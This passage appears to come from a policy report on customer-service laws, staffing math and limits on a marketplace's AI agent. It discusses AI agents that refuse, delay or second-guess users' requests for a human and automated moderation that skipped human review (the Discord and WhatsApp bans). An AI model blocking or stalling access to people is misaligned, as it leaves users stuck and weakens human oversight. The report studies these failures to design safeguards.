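The marketplace's AI agent works through the night, when its staff may be off. If the agent suspends a seller at 7 p.m. on Friday and the phone lines open at 9 a.m. on Monday, she waits 62 hours to talk to anyone. If someone then answers her call within two minutes, the log shows a fast response because it leaves out the 62 hours.

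Spain's act ties customer service hours to business hours. For an online company, business hours are the times when consumers can buy, so a marketplace that always takes orders would apparently need people available around the clock. Suppliers of continuous basic services, such as electricity, must generally take reports of interruptions 24 hours a day.

California lets a business keep its usual customer service hours and close on holidays. Under the act, regular hours include ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. An earlier version required service from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. daily but didn't name a time zone, so CalChamber complained in an April letter that companies might need staff around the clock for Californians traveling abroad. The marketplace can avoid that objection by naming the time zone in its terms.

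It could also keep a small night team for suspended sellers. If that costs too much, it could stop the agent from suspending full-time sellers when no human is available, unless waiting would let a fraud continue.

A booked call can be better for the customer than waiting in a queue because she can get on with her day. It also lets the company spread its work over quieter hours. But someone has to decide whether a booking counts as meeting the time limit.

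California's act lets the company choose whether to connect a caller immediately or schedule an appointment. A company could apparently give every caller an appointment for the next business day and never connect anyone immediately, even though the act is widely described as a 15-minute rule. Someone who asked on the Friday afternoon before a Monday holiday might not get a call until Tuesday. The act also has no specific rule for missed appointments, although a company that often missed them would struggle to show good faith.

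Pharmacies in California can instead return a call within one business hour. Requests by email, web form or voicemail do not start the 15-minute clock. A company could therefore reduce its obligations by making its web form easier to find than its chat.

Spain's act requires an answer in real time, so a booked call does not seem to satisfy the three-minute rule. A customer who is unhappy with the first employee can ask for a supervisor or a quality department, which must normally take over during the same conversation. The act allows a later call only if that transfer would take three minutes or more, and the company must then call back on the same working day.

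The marketplace could count a booked call only if the customer chose it over waiting and the staff kept the appointment.

### Later holds and the final decision

A customer may have to keep waiting after she reaches an employee, who may put her on hold or transfer her. California's act calls for a good-faith effort to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to one hour. A seller who waits 14 minutes for the first employee and is then put on hold three times for 14 minutes each has waited 56 minutes, and the company has exceeded neither limit.

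Spain's act has no similar cap on holds, but it forbids companies to cut off a customer because the wait has become too long. This rules out an easy way to improve their response-time figures.

Resolving the case needs a separate deadline, and California's act has none. Article 17 of BOE's text sets three:

- Companies must resolve complaints and queries as soon as possible, and within 15 working days at most, unless the rules for their sector set a different limit.
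- They must answer complaints about billing or improper charges within five days.
- Suppliers of continuous basic services must answer queries about interruptions within two hours.

The two-hour rule requires a company to give an explanation and estimate when the service will return, but not to complete a repair. For the other complaints, Article 13 bars generic replies. A company that refuses a request must give precise reasons and address every point the customer raised, and it cannot close the case just because the deadline has passed.

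Article 13 also contains a possible loophole. If a complaint is incomplete, the customer gets at least ten working days to complete it, and the company's deadline starts only once the complaint is complete. A company could therefore delay its deadline by repeatedly asking for more information. To prevent this, the marketplace should ask for all the documents it needs at once and pause its deadline only while it waits for the seller to send them.

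Even without such delays, 15 working days would leave a suspended seller without income for three weeks, so the marketplace should keep to its own limit of two. Spain's act offers another way to reduce the harm. If a customer of a continuing service such as electricity complains about the reason for a threatened suspension, the company generally may not cut her off until it has given her a reasoned answer. When a suspension is not urgent, the marketplace could likewise warn the seller and review her case before stopping her sales.

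### How California moved from five minutes to 15

California's bill was much stricter at first. In January, Rick Chavez Zbur, the Assembly member who wrote it, wanted people to reach a live representative within five minutes by both chat and phone (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). By the end of May, his office was describing a good-faith effort to connect people within 15 minutes. It still stressed the harm that delays can do to people who need medication, health care or help with a utility account.

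CalMatters keeps the successive versions of the bill, which changed as follows:

| Version (2026) | Reaching a person | Booked call instead | Holds after connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 19 | Within five minutes | No provision | Five minutes each, ten in total |
| April 14 | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes | If the customer chooses it | 15 minutes each, one hour in total |
| June 10 | Same | If the company offers it, normally within one hour | Same |
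| June 25 and final act | Same | If the company offers it, within one business day | Same |

The less obvious changes probably matter more than the increase from five minutes to 15. In March, a company had to connect the customer, but from April it only had to make a good-faith effort to do so, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said significantly reduced the burden of complying. From June, the company rather than the customer chose whether the customer would wait or book a call, and the longest delay before a booked call then grew from about an hour to a business day.

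The June 25 version also dropped the April version's requirement that companies estimate how long it would take to connect a customer. An estimate takes little effort and would help a seller decide whether to stay in the queue or book a call, so the marketplace might as well give one.

Industry groups continued to oppose the bill after winning many of these changes. In June CalChamber called the longer times and the good-faith standard "meaningful improvements," but it wanted calls booked up to 48 hours ahead to count. It also objected to the requirement that a company's standards be "designed and intended" to achieve compliance, because courts would then have to examine the company's intentions. The legislature kept that wording.

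### Arguments over fixed time limits

The opponents' main argument was that time limits would make service worse. In its April letter against the five-minute version, CalChamber describes a caller who says he is the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. Staff must confirm the death, the caller's identity and his legal authority, and a grieving relative may give incomplete information on the first call. An employee who could keep him on hold for only five minutes at a time, and ten in total, might skip a check and hand the pension to a fraudster.

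Internet Works, an association of online companies, made a similar complaint about the 15-minute version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes its warning that the limits would push staff to put speed ahead of solving the customer's problem.

The executor's case is a good argument against very short limits on holds, but a weaker one against limiting the time taken to reach a person, because such a limit doesn't require staff to hurry once they have answered. They can also end the call, check his documents properly and ring him back.

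Staff may still feel pressure to finish quickly if other people are waiting, especially at a company with too few employees. Hiring more people or offering booked calls would relieve that pressure. Time limits could plausibly cause more errors, but neither the Chamber, in its letters, nor the supporters whom the legislative committees quote gives any data on whether this happens.

In April the Assembly committee said the bill would not apply where time pressure might lead to fraud, unauthorized access or financial harm. The final act contains no such exception. That is probably better, since a company could have invoked the exception for almost any call about money.

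Peaks in demand are a more practical difficulty. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the five-minute rule ignored routine swings in demand, which are one of the main reasons companies use chatbots. CalChamber adds that without call-backs, businesses might always have to staff for their busiest moments.

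California's final act deals with most of this by allowing appointments. It also excuses delays caused by emergencies, outages and other unforeseen events. Spain's percentage gives companies some room too, whichever way courts read it. But a rush that happens every year, such as the marketplace's returns after Christmas, should not count as unforeseen, because the company can hire for January.

CalChamber makes a stronger argument when it warns that uniform limits could stop companies from putting urgent cases first. If every request has the same three-minute limit, an employee who helps a suspended seller before a buyer with a late parcel may make the company miss its target. The marketplace can solve this by setting a separate limit for each type of case, and a legislature could do the same.

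The Reason Foundation would replace time limits with a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved effectively, by a human or a machine. This is appealing because a suspended seller wants her account back more than she wants a conversation. But someone has to judge whether a problem is resolved, and a company may well count it as resolved once its AI agent has rejected the appeal. An outsider can check a waiting time much more easily, as long as the company records it.

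The Reason Foundation pointed out that the bill did not require companies to log their response times, so the attorney general would have had to prove repeated delays from consumers' complaints alone. Zbur's January outline had called for tracking mechanisms, but the later versions and the final act left them out. In Spain, the company bears the burden of proving that it complied, which gives it a strong reason to keep good records.

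### What companies promise voluntarily

Companies can publish a time limit without a law requiring it. CalChamber argues that the five-minute rule was unnecessary because businesses do not want dissatisfied customers, and notes that many already offer call-backs. In its letters, CalChamber does not name a company that promises the public access to a human within a set time.

PayPal promises a live agent but doesn't specify how soon a customer will reach one. Meta advertises 24-hour support, which covers opening hours but not waiting times. But large business customers commonly buy support contracts with guaranteed response times, so companies know how to write such terms when a customer has enough bargaining power.

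It is unclear whether any major AI company promises its ordinary users access to a human within a fixed time. An AI company that uses software to suspend accounts could adopt much the same terms as the marketplace.

### A model clause for the marketplace

The clause below is written for the marketplace's buyers and sellers. All its figures are illustrative, and its decision deadlines match the previous section's guarantees for each type of case.

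1. The clock starts when you ask for a person by button, message or voice, in any words. It starts even if our AI agent fails to pass on your request. We send you a receipt showing the time and an estimate of your wait.
2. The clock stops when a trained member of staff who can open your case answers you in real time. An automatic message does not stop it.
3. In each calendar month, we answer at least 95% of requests within three minutes and every request within 15 minutes. We meet these limits separately for suspended sellers and for everyone else. If you give up after more than three minutes, we count your request as late.
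4. We answer suspended sellers and people whose payments we have withheld at any hour. We answer everyone else from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day, in the time zone of your account address. If you ask outside those hours, the clock starts when we open.
5. You may book a call within one working day instead of waiting. We count it as on time only if you chose it and we call within ten minutes of the agreed time.
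6. We do not keep you on hold for more than five minutes at a time or 15 minutes in total. If we need longer, the same employee calls you back at a time you choose.
7. A member of staff with the power to change the decision reviews a suspension within two working days of your request, and a refused large refund within five. If a fraud flag blocks your payment, we tell you and review the flag within one working day, whether or not you ask. We give written reasons. If we need documents, we ask for all of them together on the first working day and pause the deadline only until you send them.
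8. An outage or emergency beyond our control pauses these limits while it lasts, and we publish the dates. A busy period does not.
9. We log every request, its waiting time and its result. If we review your suspension late, we pay you a fixed sum for each day of delay.

With the 100 requests described earlier, the marketplace would break the third paragraph of the commitment in two ways. It answered only 80% of people within three minutes, and it left five people waiting 40 minutes. The 15-minute maximum is the hardest term to keep, because one bad hour can break it. If the marketplace cannot meet that maximum, it should publish a longer one, such as 30 minutes, and offer booked calls as soon as the queue starts growing.

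## Staffing the commitment

The marketplace has promised to answer 95% of requests within three minutes, so it has to work out how many people that takes. Suppose each of its 60 requests an hour occupies a member of staff for 12 minutes, including the notes afterwards. That makes 12 hours of work for every hour on the clock, and a manager might conclude that 12 people are enough. In fact, with only 12 the queue would keep growing. (All the marketplace's figures in this section are illustrative.)

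### Why waits rise steeply near full use

Even if requests average one a minute, ten may come in five minutes and none in the next five. Staff cannot save idle time from a quiet spell for the next rush, so a team with no slack never catches up once it falls behind.

Fourteen people can handle 70 requests an hour, ten more than arrive, and they use that spare capacity to clear any queue. If one of them calls in sick, the spare capacity falls to five requests an hour, so the average wait nearly triples.

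| Staff on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait | Answered within 3 minutes | Answered within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | Keeps growing | n/a | n/a |
| 13 | 92% | 8.5 minutes | 45% | 80% |
| 14 | 86% | 2.9 minutes | 71% | 96% |
| 15 | 80% | 1.3 minutes | 85% | 99% |
| 16 | 75% | 37 seconds | 92% | Over 99% |
| 17 | 71% | 18 seconds | 96% | Over 99% |

The marketplace needs 17 people to keep its three-minute promise, but 14 would be enough for a 15-minute one. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum's 2003 review of call-center research shows the same pattern in 3,867 hours of records from a small, real center, where average waits climb sharply as staff approach full use.

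The 17 people are idle 29% of the time. A manager looking for savings will notice this, but the marketplace would miss its target without that idle time.

### The Erlang C formula

The table comes from a formula called Erlang C, which Gans and colleagues describe as the simplest and most widely used model for managing call centers. It needs five quantities:

- *λ* is the number of requests per hour, here 60.
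- *μ* is the number of requests one employee can finish per hour, here five.
- *R* is the workload, *λ* divided by *μ*. Here it is 12, the average number of staff who are busy.
- *N* is the number of staff on duty, which must be greater than *R*.
- *T* is the time limit in hours, so three minutes is 0.05.

The probability that a new request finds everyone busy and has to wait is

$$C = \frac{\dfrac{R^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-R}}{\displaystyle\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\frac{R^m}{m!}+\frac{R^N}{N!}\cdot\frac{N}{N-R}}$$

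Here *N*! means *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1, and the sum adds up one term for each whole number *m* from 0 to *N* − 1. The share of requests that staff answer within the limit is then

$$P(\text{wait}\le T)=1-C\,e^{-(N\mu-\lambda)T}$$

where *e* is about 2.718 and *Nμ* − *λ* is the spare capacity per hour.

With 17 staff, *C* is about 0.127 and the spare capacity is 25 requests an hour. Three minutes is 0.05 hours, so the exponent is −25 × 0.05, or −1.25, and *e* to the power of −1.25 is about 0.287. The share answered within three minutes is therefore 1 − 0.127 × 0.287, or about 96.4%. With 14 staff and a 15-minute limit, *C* is about 0.482, the exponent is −2.5, and the share is about 96.0%.

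The marketplace also promised that nobody would wait longer than 15 minutes. Even with 17 staff, the formula predicts that about one request in 4,000 will wait longer than that. At 60 requests an hour for 12 hours a day, that is roughly one a week, so the marketplace needs booked calls as a fallback.

Keeping 17 people answering requests from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day takes 1,428 staff hours a week. If each employee spends 30 hours a week answering requests, after training, meetings and sick leave, the marketplace needs 48 employees, plus a night team for suspended sellers.

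### Where the formula goes wrong

Erlang C assumes requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. It also assumes staff take them in the order they arrive, most cases are short and a few are very long, and nobody gives up waiting.

The Erlang C staffing formula assumes that callers never hang up, which is false. ICMI, a call-center training organization, points out that callers who hang up leave less work for the staff, so the formula predicts longer waits than people really experience. A company might therefore feel safe hiring fewer people than the formula indicates.

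That would be a mistake if the people who hang up call again. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) studies Missouri's call centers for food benefits, where applicants had to complete an interview. So many failed to get through that in one month of 2023 half of all applicants were refused for missing the interview. A court ruled that the state had violated their right to due process. The agency had estimated that it needed more than 400 staff working only on calls to answer 80% within two minutes. It had between 200 and 300, who also had other work.

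Federal guidance for these call centers mentions a refinement called Erlang-A, which allows for callers who give up but assumes they never call back. Daw and colleagues argue that it underestimates the staff needed, because people who need food assistance keep calling. The court data did not track repeat calls, so the researchers inferred them from the plaintiffs' accounts and patterns in call volume.

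Erlang C is probably the better guide for sellers, because a suspended seller will keep calling, whereas a buyer with a late parcel may give up. The marketplace should also link repeated attempts by the same person. Otherwise she will appear in its log as several people who each waited a short time.

### Longer cases after the AI agent has taken the easy ones

The 12-minute average is unlikely to last. If handling time rises by 20%, to 14.4 minutes, the same 17 people would answer only about 76% of requests within three minutes. The marketplace would need 20 people to get back above 95%.

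An AI agent tends to lengthen the average time staff spend on a request, because it resolves easy requests and leaves them the harder ones. Suppose that of every 100 requests, 70 are easy and take six minutes each, while 30 are hard and take 26. If the agent resolves 50 of the easy ones, the average for the rest rises from 12 minutes to 18. The number of requests has halved, but the work has fallen only from 1,200 minutes to 900, so a manager who halved the staff would have far too few people.

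People also reach an employee after an agent has failed to help them. The employee has to read what the agent said, check whether it was true and perhaps undo something it did. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that when Alibaba's agent reached its limits and handed over a seller's chat, it took 19% longer than a comparable chat that humans handled throughout.

Britain's tax authority had a similar experience when it moved simple queries online. According to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024), the authority's advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than three years earlier, but the average call took 21% longer, rising from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds. Total time on calls therefore fell by only 6%.

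The National Audit Office could not say how much of the increase came from losing the easy calls. Staff might also have become less efficient, or callers who finally got through might have raised more problems at once. Both could happen at the marketplace too, so it should plan from the total hours its staff spend on cases, because the number of requests can fall much faster than those hours.

### When the AI agent causes the rush

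Erlang C assumes that people call independently, which is false when the AI agent makes the same mistake about all of them. Suppose a faulty update wrongly suspends 2,000 accounts, and every owner asks for a human. At 12 minutes each, that is 400 hours of work. Ordinary requests occupy 12 of the 17 staff on average, so the remaining five would need 80 hours to finish it. Even if all 17 did nothing else, they would need about 23.5 hours.

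Reviewing the suspensions would be harder still. If a proper review takes an hour, finishing all 2,000 within two eight-hour working days would take 125 reviewers.

Errors on this scale happen. Washenko (2026) reported in July that the messaging service Discord had wrongly banned around 8,200 accounts, in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*. LEVEL UP's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks Due to AI Moderation* explains that a human moderator normally checks a flagged account before any ban, but that the bug skipped this step. Users suspected that pictures of grids, such as chessboards and spreadsheets, had triggered the bans.

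Discord's error built up over weeks, and only about 200 of the bans came in the last weekend. At that pace, a support team might handle the calls without noticing that they share a cause. WhatsApp's error on August 3, 2026 was much more sudden. According to Techlusive's *WhatsApp glitch accidentally bans accounts, lock out users worldwide* (2026), WhatsApp's automated moderation locked out thousands of people, including some who ran businesses on the service. WhatsApp notified them that reviews usually took less than 24 hours. Meta restored accounts but did not disclose how many it had locked.

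The quickest remedy is to reverse the decisions in bulk, as Discord did. The marketplace can do this only if it records which version of the software made each decision and under which rule. A bulk reversal would also let some real fraudsters back in, but the marketplace could limit the damage by briefly holding payouts to the most suspicious accounts. It should tell the owners at once, because those who don't know their accounts have been reopened will still call.

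Some people will still need help. After Discord announced that it had reversed the bans, some users complained that they were still locked out. If 5% of the marketplace's 2,000 sellers had that problem, they would create 20 hours of work, which five spare staff could finish in four hours.

Call-backs save people from waiting on the line but don't reduce the 400 hours of work. Five spare staff can return 25 calls an hour, or 300 in a 12-hour day, so the last seller would wait almost a week for a booked call, which the marketplace has promised within one working day.

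Reserve staff add capacity, and the marketplace would need 45 of them on top of its usual 17 people to speak to all 2,000 sellers in eight hours. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (Koçağa, 2014) models a center that sends calls to an outside firm whenever its own queue is too crowded. That avoids paying a large reserve to sit idle, but an outside employee who can't lift a suspension can only talk to the seller. The marketplace would also have to train the reserve in advance. According to Gans and colleagues, hiring and training a new employee takes two or three months in many centers.

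### A cap on suspensions

The marketplace could instead prevent the rush by limiting how many accounts the agent may suspend before a human steps in. The limit should depend on how many suspensions the marketplace's reviewers can handle.

As with calls, reviewers must be able to finish cases faster than new ones arrive. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) applies this condition to software that refers uncertain cases to human experts.

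Suppose the marketplace has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews, enough for 60 one-hour reviews. Planning to use only 80% of that time leaves room for slow cases and lowers the number to 48. If half of suspended sellers normally ask for a review, the reviewers could keep up with 96 suspensions a day, but 48 is the safer cap for the agent because nearly all suspended sellers would ask after a faulty update. Once the agent reaches the cap, a human must approve each further suspension, so the faulty update would suspend 48 accounts instead of 2,000.

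*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a similar cap for institutions that review submissions and applies it to the time reviewers actually spend. If an institution relies on an estimate instead and the cases turn out to be harder than expected, its reviewers will be overloaded. The marketplace should therefore lower its cap when reviews start taking longer.

An organization with too few reviewers will be tempted to tell them to speed up instead of hiring more. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI output and predicts that they will check less of it as their queue grows. This prediction is plausible, but it comes from a mathematical model rather than observation of real reviewers.

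Software can also protect reviewers by sending them fewer cases. When review time runs short, the system in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* allows more errors and decides more cases by itself. That keeps the queue short, but on the marketplace it would cause more wrongful suspensions when reviewers had no time to correct them.

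The main objection to a cap is that a real wave of fraud would look much like a faulty update. Criminals might open hundreds of throwaway accounts to use up the day's suspensions. A manager on duty could check a random sample and raise the cap if the suspensions were sound. New accounts with no sales could have a separate cap, since their owners have less to lose. The cap should also run in separate software from the agent, because Discord's bug shows that a fault can bypass a human check.

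### One queue, separate teams or priority

Suspended sellers make six of the marketplace's 60 requests an hour. The marketplace could give them their own team, but a small team has few people to share the work in a sudden rush. Meeting the three-minute target with separate teams would take 20 people, four for the sellers and 16 for everyone else, while a shared team would need 17.

A shared team can still answer sellers first. With 14 staff and a single queue, everyone waits 2.9 minutes on average. If sellers go to the front of the queue, without interrupting calls in progress, their average wait falls to 27 seconds, while everyone else's rises only to 3.2 minutes.

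Priority works this well only while urgent cases are rare. Suppose the agent makes an error that raises the sellers' requests from six an hour to 80. The 17 staff can handle 85 requests an hour, which leaves room for only five of the 54 other people who call each hour. After eight hours, 392 of them are waiting, and the newest would wait about 78 hours at that rate. If the sellers' requests reached 85 an hour, nobody else would get through until the rush ended.

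The marketplace can prevent this with a maximum wait, for example by moving anyone who has waited ten minutes ahead of sellers who called more recently. But with 134 requests an hour and capacity for 85, people in both groups will soon be waiting more than ten minutes, and the rule will only spread the delay between them. The marketplace would still have to bring in reserve staff or reverse the suspensions.

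### What the staff cost

Gans and colleagues report that wages typically make up 60% to 70% of a call center's operating costs. If an employee costs the marketplace $30 an hour, the 17 staff needed for the three-minute promise cost $8.50 per request. The 14 needed for the 15-minute promise cost $7, so the faster response adds $1.50 per request, or about 21%.

Large companies would need proportionally fewer extra staff to meet a faster target, because random peaks in requests matter less in a big team. At 600 requests an hour, the marketplace would need about 128 people for the three-minute target and 123 for the 15-minute one, a difference of about 4%.

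This weakens the business groups' warnings about cost. In its April letter, CalChamber claimed that if every business had to offer a toll-free line, each would need dozens of call centers with hundreds or even thousands of workers, and that customers would pay for them. It gave no calculation. A company that has been turning people away would need more staff, but mostly to answer those people at all, and if the company is large, answering them quickly would take relatively few additional workers.

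More people may ask for a human once they have a right to one. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast that AI regulation would increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028, as customers skip the AI and ask for a person by default. Mitchell (2026), in *California Lawmaker Proposes 5-Minute Human Customer Support Rule for Big Businesses*, describes the forecast as an increase of "as much as 30%." Gartner did not explain in its announcement how it reached the figure, and it sells advice to the businesses that would have to prepare for the increase.

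If the forecast came true at the marketplace, requests would rise from 60 to 78 an hour. The existing 17 staff would answer only about 55% of them within three minutes, and the marketplace would need 21 staff. Mitchell notes that AI tools could offset some of the increase by drafting replies and summarizing cases for staff. Companies could also fix the problems that make people call, which could help a great deal in some places. Britain's tax authority estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 came from its own failures and delays, customers' errors, or people checking on progress.

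Gartner also forecast that by 2030 generative AI would cost over $3 per resolved case, more than many offshore human agents cost. This forecast is even less certain than the one about regulation because it depends on AI suppliers raising prices and companies giving AI harder work.

Some companies have already found that they cut too many people. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. The staff's union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. Weeks later the bank reversed the cuts. In a statement quoted in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error*, it admitted that it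 had not considered everything relevant to the decision, but did not say whether calls had risen.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs, according to Boston 25 News' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*. Klarna still uses AI for routine questions.

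It is hard to know how common these reversals are. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* cites a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers, 32% of whom said their organization had cut a job mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. The survey covered all kinds of work and came from Robert Half, a staffing firm that profits from hiring. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service managers in October 2025 and found that only 20% had cut staff because of AI. It forecast that half the companies that blamed job cuts on AI would rehire by 2027.

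AI agents have improved a great deal since Klarna and the Australian bank changed course, so a company that cuts staff now may not have to reverse itself. But the bank and its union disagreed about whether calls were rising. The marketplace should wait to cut jobs until total hours of human work, including overtime and managers' time on the phones, have stayed lower for several months and through the post-Christmas returns period.

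## Limiting what the AI agent may do before it hands over

Having enough staff to answer within three minutes does not help a suspended seller if the marketplace's AI agent never puts her in the queue. The agent may ignore her request for a person or fail to detect that her case needs one.

A request for a person is easy to recognize, so the marketplace can require the agent to honor every one. Detection is guesswork, and the marketplace has to decide how many mistakes it will accept. People get stuck when a company treats requests as guesswork too, and lets the agent judge whether someone who has asked for a human really needs one. (The marketplace's figures in this section are illustrative, as before.)

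### Whether the agent may refuse or delay a request

A reasonable argument for letting the agent try again first is that some people ask for a human out of habit, and the agent could help them sooner. If one more attempt settled 15 of the marketplace's 60 hourly requests, at 12 minutes of staff time each, it would save three hours of staff time every hour, and 15 buyers would get their refunds without waiting.

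But the agent would have to know which 15. If it suspended a seller because it mistook a busy week for fraud, it may well make the same mistake about her appeal, and about whether a human should review it. Rechecking sometimes helps. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) had an AI agent recheck certain refunds, exchanges and cancellations before carrying them out, and it handled complicated retail requests more reliably. The marketplace's agent can do the same before it suspends the seller, when it can still correct a mistake without harming her.

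Delay can do nearly as much harm as refusal because people give up. If 10% of the people who reach each extra automated step give up there, three steps lose about 27 of every 100 people who asked for a human. Someone reading the log would find no refusals and may conclude that these people changed their minds.

A company sometimes has good reason to block someone, such as a caller who repeatedly threatens staff or a fraudster who uses software to send thousands of requests. A member of staff should decide whether to block them, based on their conduct rather than on whether the complaint looks weak. To handle floods of requests, the marketplace can allow each account one place in the queue, so that asking again doesn't move anyone up or down.

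Otherwise, the agent should never refuse a request for a human or make anyone wait longer than the queue requires. It can ask or offer anything useful while the person waits.

### Concrete limits

The marketplace could turn this into five rules for its agent:

1. Users can ask for a person from the first message onward, and the option stays on the screen.
2. Asking takes one step, which may be a button, a menu choice or a request in any words.
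3. Users do not have to give a reason or let the agent try first.
4. The agent may ask one question, but only after it has put the user in the queue, and she keeps her place if she ignores it.
5. Triage may decide who goes first and which employee answers. It may not reject a request, close it or send the user back to a help page.

The most useful question is probably which order or account the request concerns, because the employee can then open the file before speaking. With 17 staff on duty, the average wait is 18 seconds, so an employee may answer before the user has finished typing.

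The agent can also make an offer when it confirms the buyer's place, such as "You are third in the queue, or I can refund this order now." If she accepts, she gets her money back and leaves the queue, so the marketplace keeps much of the saving from those 15 easy cases. The offer has to be something that would settle the matter, since a link to the returns policy, for example, would only delay her further.

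The one-question limit applies only after someone has asked for a person. While the agent is still handling a case, it may need to ask more questions. A buyer might want to exchange a coat if her size is in stock and otherwise get a refund, and she might change her mind about the color halfway through. Chen and colleagues found that extra turns in the conversation helped with requests like this, but warned that adding them everywhere would slow down routine service.

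Triage needs a limit on delay as well as a ban on rejection, so the marketplace's maximum wait has to apply to the triage software too.

Software will also sort some cases wrongly. A seller who writes that her "payment is late" may mean the agent has frozen her earnings, and triage could classify this as a buyer's late refund. If triage can only rank cases, she waits longer than she should but still reaches an employee, who can raise her priority. If triage could also reject cases, probably nobody would notice the mistake.

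### Identity checks

Identity checks are the best argument for making people complete an automated step before they reach a human. Suppose the agent can verify a caller in 40 seconds and an employee needs two minutes. At 60 calls an hour, leaving the check to the agent saves two hours of staff time every hour, or the work of two employees. The check also protects customers from criminals who impersonate them.

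However, the people who most need help often can't pass login or verification checks. Natalia Garcia could not log in to her disabled Facebook account to appeal. If a thief takes over a seller's account and changes the phone number, the marketplace will send its verification code to the thief.

The marketplace can get most of the benefit of the identity check by requiring it before anyone acts on an account, but not before a seller reaches a person. The agent starts the check while the seller waits for an employee. If she passes, the employee can open her file and act on it as soon as he answers. If she fails or skips it, he still answers, but the software keeps the account locked until he verifies her another way, such as from documents. An impostor could then talk to an employee without getting any money or information.

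This takes more staff time than turning away everyone who fails, because some of them will be impostors and others will have forgotten a password. But turning them all away would leave victims of account theft with nobody to tell.

### What Spain requires and New York City proposes

Spain's customer service act already rules out many delays. Article 8.2 lets a customer ask for a person at any moment, whether or not the bot has failed. The three-minute limit starts with her request, so any time the company spends making her try the bot again counts toward it. But the act does not appear to cap the number of steps before the handover, so a company could still ask several quick questions as long as a person answers within three minutes.

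On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service that would cover telephone menus as well as AI chatbots. According to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), companies would have to give consumers "a single-step transfer mechanism" to a human representative or, if none is available, instructions for getting human help another way.

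Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) explains that a button, a voice command or a menu option would be enough to request a human. The company could not put the user through more automated stages or make her justify her request. The marketplace's agent would therefore break the rule if it required an answer to its one question before starting the transfer.

Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the proposal would apply to any company doing business in the city and covers systems in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. Infobae adds that it would not cover airlines and national banks because they come under federal jurisdiction, although the National Law Review treats the question of banks as open. On the marketplace, the rule would help the buyer with the broken laptop,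 since it covers refunds and purchase disputes, but probably not the suspended seller, because it protects consumers.

News reports have been unclear about whether a chatbot must fail before a consumer can reach a human. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a duty to connect people to a human if the chatbot cannot fulfill their requests. The requirement that The Legal 500 describes has no such condition, so a consumer could ask for a person even if the chatbot was doing well.

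A one-step transfer also avoids much of the main business objection, because a company can provide it without judging whether the chatbot works. Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot really solves a problem. That is a fair question about another part of the proposal, which would stop companies from advertising customer service and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't help.

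Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions whether representatives who must follow scripts or lack authority will solve customers' problems, according to the National Law Review. He also warns that the cost of complying may raise prices. Both are possible. A one-step transfer connects the buyer to an employee but doesn't give that employee the authority to decide her refund.

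The list of alternatives is a more serious weakness. Infobae lists them as the company's service hours, a telephone number, a live chat, an email address, a web form, or a way to leave a message with a stated response time. The National Law Review reports that a company could use them when no representative is available or when the queue is unreasonably long. A company that hires too few people will always have a long queue, so it could send nearly everyone to a web form. Spain's time limit makes that harder. A legislature could sensibly require both a single step and a deadline.

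The New York proposal is not yet law. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), published on November 26, still describes it as proposed. Sundaram and the National Law Review give November 19 as the date of the public hearing, but an October 30 article in The Legal 500 gives December 18 for both the hearing and the comment deadline. The city may have postponed the hearing. WilmerHale was still advising companies in late November to comment before the city settled the text, which fits the December date better but doesn't confirm it.

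The rule has no effective date either. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, told reporters that the timing would depend on how many comments the department received, and that companies would then get a transition period.

### What happened when Alibaba's agent handed over

The best evidence on how handovers turn out comes from Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes a field experiment there in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats.

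Humans handled every chat for the first two weeks of August. On August 15, Alibaba gave an AI agent to 302 randomly chosen workers. The agent took their standard chats under their supervision, and they kept handling the rest. The other 345 workers kept handling all their chats without it. The researchers compared how each group's results changed over the following 17 days. Standard chats made up only 5.8% of the total, so the agent's share of the work was small.

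In those standard chats, the agent cut chat time by 16.8% but lowered the average customer rating by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within a week about the same problem did not clearly change. Ratings for the workers' other chats rose slightly, by 0.091 points, apparently because workers with less to do switched between customers less often.

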